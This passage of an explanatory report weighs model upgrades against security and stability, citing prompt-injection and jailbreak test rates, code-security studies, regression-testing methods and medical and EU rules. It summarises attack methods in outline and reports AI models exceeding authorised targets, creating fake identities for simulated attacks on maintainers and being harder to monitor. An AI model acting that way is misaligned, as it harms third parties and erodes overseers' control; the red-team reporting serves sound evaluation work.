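If real attacks resembled the test, an attacker would break into 55 of every 1,000 systems running Opus 4.8 and 20 of every 1,000 running Opus 5. A working patch would prevent all of these break-ins. A customer who upgraded on the first day would still face more than a third of the old risk afterwards.

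Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers may find situations the testers did not include.

Other Claude releases show smaller or less even gains. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result at the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, but judged it only "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 across all of Anthropic's tests of attacks on tool-using models. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, partly based on a new benchmark. The same document lists minor regressions. Sonnet 5 was somewhat easier to mislead when someone else had written the beginning of its answer or had put harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model).

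TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol as about 0.05% when a malicious instruction came from the user and 3.77% when it was hidden in material the model retrieved. The first figure comes from attacks generated by OpenAI's own testing model, and outsiders may attack differently. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper model of the same generation, did slightly better than Sol on hidden instructions, at 2.94%, so a customer cannot assume that the flagship is the most resistant model in a range.

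### Jailbreaks and the Fable 5.1 point release

Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its point release, Fable 5.1, with the same 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored open-weight model generated two types of attack. One repeatedly reworded a request based on the target's answers, and the other used a single persuasive message. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judges rated the answer harmful.

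| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, repeated rewording | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, single persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that the model answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among answered attempts, repeated rewording | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| ASR among answered attempts, single persuasive message | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

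The combined rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Some of Fable 5's advantage came from returning nothing to 44% of the attempts, since an empty answer cannot be harmful. Among attempts that got an answer, Franco found that repeated rewording worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but the single persuasive message still worked at clearly different rates on all three models.

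The comparison has a serious weakness, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of both types of attack about equally, whereas persuasion gained far more. This argument isn't conclusive, because a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well the attacker words it, while repeated rewording lets a weaker attacker make up for a poor first message. A stronger attacker could therefore gain more on persuasion. Franco defends only the direction of the change and treats its size as uncertain.

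Anthropic's own tests suggest a smaller change in the same direction. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reviews Anthropic's documentation, reports that resistance to prompt injection improved. The release may therefore have helped a company that uses the model to process incoming e-mail, even though it made a public chatbot easier to misuse.

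The results also differ by subject. Under repeated rewording, the success rate on child-safety requests fell with each version, from 18.6% to 10.2% to 5.5%. But on criminal and economic requests, the success rate of the single persuasive message rose from 0.5% against Fable 5 to 15.7% against Fable 5.1. A school could therefore reasonably decide to upgrade while a bank decides not to.

### Changes over several generations

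Mitra's Gemma study covers a longer period, from 2024 to 2026. Mitra ran an automated search for successful attacks three times on each of four generations. The average attack success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Someone who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 therefore got a model that was easier to attack, and didn't get one that was harder to attack than Gemma 2 until Gemma 4.

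Every run against Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. Chance alone would separate two models this completely one time in ten, because it happens in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. A simpler test gives the pattern some support. When Mitra sent 400 standard harmful requests without searching for better attacks, Gemma 3 was again the worst, at 11.3%, and no other generation exceeded 5.2%.

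The reason for the setback is unclear. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disturbed its earlier safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest generation tested. The tested models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so the results don't separate the effect of a new generation from the effect of size. Gemma 4 cut the attack success rate for cybercrime from Gemma 3's 83.3% to 1.9%, but its rate for misinformation was still 52.8%.

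*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models with the same prompts, so a changing attacker cannot explain its results. Professional testers wrote the 726 prompts, half of them with images. The first generation was GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and the second, tested later, was GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Human annotators, who did not know which model had produced each answer, gave 82,256 harm ratings.

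Ford and colleagues report that the attack success rate rose by 8% for the GPT models and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. These changes do not match the rates printed in the same paper. For text-only prompts, for example, the paper reports a 4% decrease from GPT-4o to GPT-5 but lists rates of 4.3% for GPT-4o and 26.2% for GPT-5. The printed rates still show a rise for GPT and Claude and a fall for Pixtral, but almost no change for Qwen. It would be unwise to rely on the size of any of these changes.

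The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer prompts outright. Training a model to stop refusing harmless requests may also make it answer more harmful ones, which could account for some of the increase. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

### Security of the code that models write

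For companies that use models to write software, the model's version may also affect how secure that software is. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases in each. Every model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 short programming tasks in five languages. The researchers ran each program twice, once to see whether it worked and once to see whether it withstood an attack. They did not ask the models for secure code, since most users don't.

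In every family, the newest release wrote more working, secure code than the oldest did. The share of programs that worked but were insecure changed less steadily. It was roughly 30% for GPT-4o, 10% for GPT-5 and 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's flagship models, it was about 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 24% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's models improved considerably, although the share of all their programs that worked but were insecure changed little. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced working code 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% of the time, so the insecure share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%. A developer who discards broken code and keeps the rest is better off with the newer model, though nearly a third of its working programs are still insecure.

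Some newer models made mistakes that older ones had avoided. In tests for code that reads beyond the memory it should use, GPT-4o never made the error, but OpenAI's newest models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow (a calculation that exceeds the largest number the program can store), but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of it among the newest models. Santos de Moura and colleagues attributed one regression to the newer models' more sophisticated code. Older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had used a plain text search, while the newest ones used a more powerful form of pattern matching that an attacker can overload.

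Upgrading the model does not fix flaws in code that an earlier version wrote. Those flaws stay in the company's products until someone finds and repairs them.

### Old attacks against old models

Even if a new version is no more robust in general, switching to it may protect a customer from attacks already in circulation. Mitra replayed the attacks developed against each Gemma generation on the others, and only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. The attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4.

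Mitra found that attacks prepared for older models transferred poorly to newer ones. This supports upgrading, because people who attack an old model can draw on everything others have published about it. But attacks also transferred poorly from newer models to older ones. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from running a different model from the one the attacker prepared for, and moving to an older version would provide some of it too.

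The benefit may also be brief. An attacker who develops new attacks against Gemma 4 succeeds 12.3% of the time, about five times as often as one who reuses attacks developed on Gemma 3. Developing new attacks takes little effort. In Franco's tests of repeated rewording, about half of the successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. A new version is therefore likely to stop people who copy published attacks for longer than it stops anyone with an automated tool. Neither Mitra nor Franco measured how many real attackers are in each group.

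### Damage when a newer model fails

A customer's risk depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage each successful attack causes. If an upgrade reduces the success rate from 5.5% to 2.0%, the damage per success would have to become 2.75 times as great to cancel the benefit. That could easily happen if a company uses the upgrade to let an assistant that used to read invoices pay them as well. The customer controls how much access the model has, and can upgrade it without giving it new permissions.

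A newer, more capable model can do more damage than an older one if an attacker takes control of an agent running on it, even if the agent's permissions stay the same. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits for them. OpenAI also found it substantially harder to monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning, according to InfoQ, so a failure could take longer to notice.

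The evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions is mixed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But Socket also cites independent evaluations, described in OpenAI's documentation, in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers. OpenAI's 0% applies only to the situations in its own test, and the independent evaluators evidently created others.

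### What a version number tells a customer

Much of a model's protection lies outside the model, and the version number does not show which protections are in place. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share a version number and an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds its own safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. In the coding tests of Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 7.03% to 2.09%. This 70% reduction is comparable to the 64% reduction between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a different test, by Gray Swan.

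Outer safeguards can also hide a regression in the underlying model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested early variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. With OpenAI's outer filters off, one variant rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds that OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the problem.

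Without other information, a customer can reasonably guess that a new major version from the same developer will resist prompt injection better and write secure, working code more often. The evidence on prompt injection comes mostly from Claude models. Better resistance to jailbreaks is less likely, given the results for Gemma 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small version change, such as 5 to 5.1 or Google's automatic redirection from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, is no basis for predicting whether security will improve or worsen.

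Version numbers from different developers are not comparable, and even within one model family, a customer can't tell from the number which weaknesses have changed. To find out, the customer needs results for both versions from the same test, run in a setting like its own and with the safeguards it will use.

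## Changes in model behaviour that make organisations wait

A new model version changes much besides its security, so it can break an application whose own code has not changed. Many organisations therefore postpone upgrades, even when they expect the new version to be better on average.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave an early demonstration of the problem in 2023, when they found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51% between March and June (cited in Cacioli, 2026, *Beyond the Mean*).

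### How a new model breaks unchanged code

Some failures appear immediately after an upgrade because newer models reject settings that older ones accepted. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes Claude Sonnet 5 as a "drop-in upgrade" for Sonnet 4.6, but lists two changes that make existing requests fail. Sonnet 5 no longer accepts custom values for temperature and two related settings, and it no longer accepts a fixed reasoning budget.

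The same change can also go unnoticed. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, ignores the temperature setting for Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. If a team had set a low temperature to get more consistent answers, its requests would fail on Anthropic's own service but succeed through OpenRouter, which would ignore the setting.

Default settings also change between models. When a program does not set how much the model should reason before answering, GPT-5.4 models commonly do no reasoning, whereas GPT-5.6 does a medium amount. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* warns that such a program can become slower and more expensive after the upgrade. It can also stop working if it calls tools through the older of OpenAI's two interfaces, because GPT-5.6 supports tool calls there only with reasoning switched off.

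Developers sometimes require a model to use a tool, for example so that it records every complaint in a database. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reject such requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and Anthropic tells Opus 5.5 customers to let the model choose instead. The application must then check for itself that the model used the tool.

Other changes affect the model's answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and other formatting, and more often asks for clarification where earlier models made an assumption. An employee can answer the question, but an automated overnight job may stop. Sonnet 5 divides text into about 30% more tokens (the units in which models read and write) than Sonnet 4.6 does, so a length limit that suited the older model may cut off an equivalent answer.

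A security improvement can itself break an application. Sonnet 5 is the first Sonnet model with real-time cybersecurity safeguards, and it may refuse requests on high-risk topics. Anthropic's servers return the refusal as a successful response, so a monitoring system that only counts errors would not detect that the model had begun refusing a security team's legitimate work.

### Item-level regressions

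Suppose a company tests an application on 1,000 cases and finds that a new model raises the number of correct answers from 900 to 930. The new model corrects 70 of the old model's errors but gets 40 cases wrong that the old model got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

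A published benchmark score would show only the rise from 90% to 93%. The company may care more about the 40 cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It has had time to learn about the old version's errors, so employees may already check those kinds of case by hand, but nobody checks the 40 because they used to work.

If each of the old errors costs the company 1 unit and each of the new ones costs c units, the upgrade saves 70 units and costs 40c. The company loses by upgrading if c is above 1.75, despite the higher accuracy. But if the upgrade also prevents attacks that would cost S units on average over the same period, the company gains whenever 70 + S is greater than 40c. With c at 3, for instance, S would have to exceed 50.

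Models can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the 40 regressions might be due to chance. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, reduced this problem by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 public test questions 50 times. They changed only the model name between versions. They counted a question as improved or regressed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance as a likely explanation.

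| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions improved | Questions regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
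| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade Xu and Wu tested made the model reliably better at some questions and reliably worse at others. Ordinary applications should not be expected to show the same rates of change, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve or decline, and rejected several well-known benchmarks on which most questions were too easy or too hard to show any change.

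The 3.9-point fall in the instruction-following score came almost entirely from formatting. Strict scoring checks an answer exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring first removes superficial formatting differences. Under loose scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.04 points lower than GPT-5.5. A person might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format could fail. Some customers could avoid most of these failures by making their software accept small variations in format, which may be quicker than waiting for a better model.

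The prompt also affects whether an upgrade helps. Search-engine researchers use language models to grade a document's relevance to a query. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested successive models on this task with two fixed prompts. With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36% on one set of documents. With a prompt that made the model work through a list of questions, the same upgrade raised agreement on those documents from 39% to 45%.

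Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% with the simple prompt, which they describe as over a quarter of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments. The 28.0% is consistent with their accuracy figures only if it is a share of all judgments, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini got about half of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments wrong. With the same prompt, the regression rate was only 2.3% for the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, which Google made for its customers by redirecting their requests. This small version change did little harm on this task, but it could do more on another.

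### Predicting which cases will fail

Testing an upgrade would take much less work if a team could tell in advance which cases the upgrade would break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for warning signs in six upgrades of small open-weight models. The candidate signs included a model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to the same text.

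The most useful sign varied by task. The new model's confidence was the most useful on multiple-choice questions, while differences between versions helped more often on code and harder mathematics. Combining several signs rarely worked better than using the best one.

Even the better results depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly, and companies often lack that information. Among those questions on one multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's confidence ranked a regressed case as riskier than an unaffected one 82% to 85% of the time. Without that information, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

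Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model gets some requests wrong that the new one gets right. This approach would also keep the old model and its security weaknesses in service. Many of the signs of a risky request require access to a model's internal calculations, which providers of hosted models do not expose, so most customers have to run their own cases on both versions.

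### Prompt migration at Tursio

Tursio sells a search tool that turns employees' questions into database queries. It built the tool on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and wrote its prompts for that model. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut the model down. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI then deprecated that model with three months' notice, and Tursio later moved to GPT-4.1.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with the old prompts, GPT-4-32k passed all of Tursio's tests, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. These losses are small, but answering one question takes 33 model calls on average. If each call independently failed 0.1% of the time, about 3% of questions would hit at least one failure.

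The old prompts left out instructions that the model had to infer. When a user asked about "the last three months", GPT-4.1 did not sort the results by date because the prompt did not include that instruction. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that the next program in the chain could not read. According to OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1, the model follows instructions more literally and infers fewer unstated rules.

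Tursio's engineers therefore rewrote the prompts, a task they call prompt migration. One prompt had three short instructions in its simplified form, and its replacement had eight formatting rules and new examples. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

The engineers also wrote 110 test questions of varying difficulty, based on hundreds of real workloads. For each new model, they now

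1. run these questions to find the tasks that fail;
2. rewrite the prompts for those tasks;
3. consult the developer's prompting guide while doing so;
4. repeat until every question passes;
5. run the older regression tests, and if any of them fail, add similar questions to the new set and start again.

Tripathi and colleagues at Tursio say that their first migration took a couple of months and that this method reduced the time to a couple of weeks. Some of the saving may have come from experience, since the engineers had already met many of the same problems. Tripathi and colleagues do not report how many people worked on either migration. Still, the difference matters for security because a couple of months is about as long as the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises before it retires a model.

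Rewriting prompts for a new model does not always help. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a maker of customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month. For one candidate replacement, the team tried prompts rewritten by hand and by automatic tools, and none was clearly better than the original.

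The two results are compatible. Verint's prompt already told the model to answer only from the documents provided and to follow a set format, which left less for the model to guess. Verint's comparisons also each had an uncertainty of about three to five points in either direction, too much to detect a change as small as Tursio's 2% loss. OpenAI advises developers to run the old prompt on the new model first and to change the prompt only where they have measured a failure.

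### How to compare two versions

A sound comparison starts with a fixed set of test cases. The best source is the application's own history: typical requests, past problem cases, and rare cases where an error would do serious harm. For each case, the team writes down what counts as a correct answer. It should also set some cases aside and not look at them while rewriting prompts. Tursio's perfect score came from tests that its engineers had used to correct the prompts, so it probably overstates how well the new prompts handle other questions.

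The team then runs the old and new versions with the same prompts, documents and settings. This may mean explicitly setting a value that the old program left to the default. If another AI model grades the answers, the team must not upgrade that model during the comparison, because Yu and colleagues' results show that a new grader can give different marks to the same text. OpenAI recommends testing prompt changes and optional features in separate runs afterwards, so the team can tell what caused an improvement or a failure.

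Each version must answer every case several times. If both versions have an 80% chance of getting each of 100 difficult cases right, a single run of each will show about 16 apparent regressions (100 × 0.8 × 0.2) and about 16 apparent improvements, even though the versions are equally accurate. Comparing two runs of the old version shows how many false regressions to expect.

Single runs also miss real changes. When Cacioli compared two versions of Llama, single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes they showed were not reliable. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions across all their comparisons. When they drew one answer at random from each version, a right answer turned wrong in only 87 of these cases. The same happened in 88 other cases that did not meet their standard for a regression.

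Ten runs may still not be enough to judge an individual case. If a case succeeds nine times out of ten on the old version and five out of ten on the new one, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 14% of the time. A team can save money by running every case a few times and then running the cases that seem to have changed many more times. It should judge those cases only by the later runs, because some of them will have looked bad in the earlier runs by chance.

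Next, the team compares the two versions case by case. In the table of 1,000 cases above, 70 cases improved and 40 regressed. If improvement and regression had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so the average improvement is probably real. The team should also group the changes by subject. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 3 overall but did worse in physics.

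People then review the cases that changed. Some will be serious errors, some will be harmless differences in wording, and in others the expected answer will turn out to be wrong. Automatic graders cannot fully replace this review. On Verint's own test set, the best grader that Casey and colleagues tried approved 5 of 14 wrong answers and rejected 3 of 40 right ones.

Casey and colleagues corrected for these mistakes with a statistical method. From the human grading, they estimated that the grader approved 90.5% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones. (These rates allow for the small sample by adding one to each count, so 5 of 14 becomes 6 of 16.) If right and wrong answers were equally common beforehand, the chance that an approved answer is right is

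0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.375) = 71%.

The same reasoning gives 13% for a rejected answer. So if the grader approves ten more answers from the new model than from the old one, the new model has probably given only about six more right answers. The full method also accounts for uncertainty in the two rates.

Human reviewers make mistakes as well. Three people at Verint graded a sample of answers, and one of them marked a wrong answer as correct after misreading the source. The three had to agree on written rules for difficult cases, such as an answer that omits one item from a requested list.

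Finally, the team applies a decision rule that it wrote before seeing the results. The rule might allow no regressions on a short list of critical cases and no more than 1% elsewhere, with limits on cost, response time and badly formatted answers. Verint's published rule was to reject a model if it was measurably less accurate than the old one, refused to answer much more often or was much slower. In practice, Verint also rejected models that it could not confidently call better. One was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had slightly higher estimated accuracy than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets, but with enough uncertainty that it might have been worse.

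That stricter rule is reasonable for a company choosing among many candidates, but poor for an upgrade that removes a security weakness, because a small test set will often fail to prove an improvement even when the new model is just as good. A better rule would be to accept the new version unless it is worse by more than an agreed margin.

### What a comparison costs and what it misses

Computing costs are usually modest. Xu and Wu collected 135,000 responses, using about 65 million input tokens and 165 million output tokens. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens), this would cost about $3,600. At the same average length, a company with 1,000 cases could run each case ten times on each of two versions for roughly $500. Long documents or agents that work for hours would cost much more.

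Staff time is the larger expense. People must collect test cases, decide what counts as a correct answer, review the changes and repair the prompts. At Verint, three assessors judged 146 answers to check how reliable the automatic graders were. The grading can be reused for later comparisons on the same test set, but a different product needs its own cases. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and has had to replace each model roughly every 12 months.

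A careful comparison can still miss rare faults. If a fault appears in none of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, it could affect up to about 0.3% of requests, at 95% confidence, or 300 a month in an application that handles 100,000. With Tursio's 110 questions, the limit would be about 2.7%, even if they were a random sample.

Past requests are also a poor guide to how people will use the application next year, and single-question tests do not show how a model behaves late in a long conversation. Accuracy tests do not measure resistance to attack. Verint's selection process considered bias, privacy, licensing, accuracy, style, speed and cost, but Casey and colleagues mention no test of prompt injection. A company that follows the same process could reject a more secure model over a small loss of accuracy without measuring the security it was giving up.

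### When stability is a good reason to wait

Waiting is easiest to defend when a comparison has found specific, harmful regressions and someone is fixing them. Tursio had failing tests, engineers who knew which prompts to change and a clear end point for the work. A company may also need more time when an error could seriously hurt someone and only a few experts can judge the answers.

A company that delays an upgrade for "stability" without trying the new version doesn't know whether the upgrade would cause problems. Waiting will not show which cases would fail, and the company will have less time to find out when the provider retires the old model. This may be common. In Kim's sample of code changes on GitHub involving retired models, 4.5% of the developers' messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of testing code. The true share of changes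 that were tested is probably higher, since some developers will have tested without recording it there.

The argument for skipping a version is better, because some of the changes cancel out. On Xu and Wu's knowledge test, 13.2% of questions changed reliably between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 12.0% changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Going directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol changed 15.6%. A team that skipped GPT-5.5 would therefore have had about 40% fewer changes to review and only one migration to organise.

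However, the technical work can accumulate when a team skips versions. Anthropic tells customers who go straight from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5 to make all the changes needed when upgrading from Sonnet 4.6, plus several more. The application also goes without the skipped version's security improvements until the next upgrade, so a team should check those improvements before deciding to wait.

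## Regulations that slow upgrades and regulations that demand them

An organisation that is satisfied with its tests of a new version may still have legal work to do before switching. In medicine, drug manufacturing and banking, regulators expect someone to approve or validate a particular version of a system, and a large enough change means repeating some of that work. Other rules set deadlines for fixing security flaws, including new deadlines that US federal agencies must meet from 7 December 2026.

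US medical rules exempt most patches that only address security, which reduces the conflict between these obligations for ordinary software. A replacement AI model usually does not qualify for that exemption, and the new federal deadlines do not cover it.

### Software changes in US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After clearance, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The manufacturer cannot sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

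The manufacturer decides whether a change reaches that threshold. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which FDA lists as final, offers a flowchart with four main questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device? If so, the manufacturer probably needs only to document it.
2. Does the change only restore the device to the specification FDA last cleared? Again, documentation is probably enough.
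3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing controls don't deal with, or does it require new controls? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could the change significantly affect the device's clinical performance? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).

In FDA's example for the first question, a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in its own device, removes it and confirms that nothing else has changed. The manufacturer records the change and can release the patch without waiting for FDA. The exemption also covers new protections, such as encryption, a passcode for remote users and an automatic timeout. If the manufacturer discovers a side effect, it has to work through the other questions, but it may not need a new 510(k) if the side effect is harmless.

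Improvements can also require clearance. FDA says a manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k) for a change intended to mitigate a known risk or significantly improve clinical results. Completely rewriting a core algorithm, such as the one that sets off the alarm on a patient monitor, may require one even if the manufacturer claims the same performance. The manufacturer must compare each new version with the one FDA last cleared, not with the previous release, so a series of small changes can eventually require a new submission.

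When only one of several changes needs FDA clearance, the manufacturer can release the others immediately if they work independently, so an ordinary patch can go out while a new feature waits. But the manufacturer can't release the security improvements in a new AI model separately.

FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the manufacturer's answers. The manufacturer also needs time beforehand to test the change and write the submission.

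Device makers also have legal duties to fix security flaws. Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and FDA explains that it requires a manufacturer seeking authorisation for a "cyber device" (broadly, one that contains software and can connect to the internet) to submit information about the device's cybersecurity. The section also requires the manufacturer to supply patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

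### Approving changes to AI devices in advance

FDA can also authorise changes before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device, and once FDA has authorised both, it can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

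- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, including the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept these three parts.

For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it every year on new scans of the same kind and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. FDA considers such retraining suitable for a plan, and also mentions support for new scanner models, updated operating systems or cloud infrastructure, and adaptation to a particular group within the original patient population.

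FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer would struggle to describe replacing the language model with its developer's next release in enough detail, because nobody yet knows how that release will behave. It would be easier to plan further training of the model already in the device, for instance to make it resist hidden instructions, with fixed tests of security and clinical accuracy.

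If a retrained model fails one of the plan's tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and will probably need a new submission. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA could go to court to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan generally requires FDA review too, so a manufacturer that didn't include security retraining can't quickly add it when someone finds a weakness.

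An authorised plan also creates work for hospitals. FDA wants the device's labelling to warn users that software updates may change its performance, inputs or use. A hospital that relies on the device may want to run its own checks after each update, even though FDA has accepted the manufacturer's method.

### Rules for European AI systems, medicines and US banks

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Providers can usually do this assessment themselves for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. For AI in a regulated product such as a medical device, an independent body that assesses the product often has to be involved.

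The EU AI Act has no general exemption for security fixes, but a fix that doesn't affect a system's compliance or purpose isn't a substantial modification. Providers can also plan some changes in advance, much as they can under an FDA change control plan. High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them, so leaving a known weakness in place could breach the Act.

The EU set these requirements to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, the Act's rules on high-risk systems don't require any company to delay an upgrade in 2026. They could discourage upgrades later, because they will generally cover a system that was on the market before they start only if its design then changes significantly.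 A company could avoid the requirements by leaving an old system unchanged.

EU rules on manufacturing medicines cover the computers that control production and store production records. The 2011 version of Annex 11 to the EU's manufacturing guide requires a defined procedure for any change to a computerised system. The company decides how much testing a change needs and doesn't need outside approval for a routine patch, but inspectors can later examine its records.

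In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision of Annex 11 that calls for prompt security patching, and a draft of Annex 22, which deals with AI. The Annex 22 draft would require companies to assess each change to a model and justify any decision not to retest it. It would also bar them from using generative AI, including language models, for critical manufacturing tasks, so they would have to deal with upgrades to such models only in less critical work.

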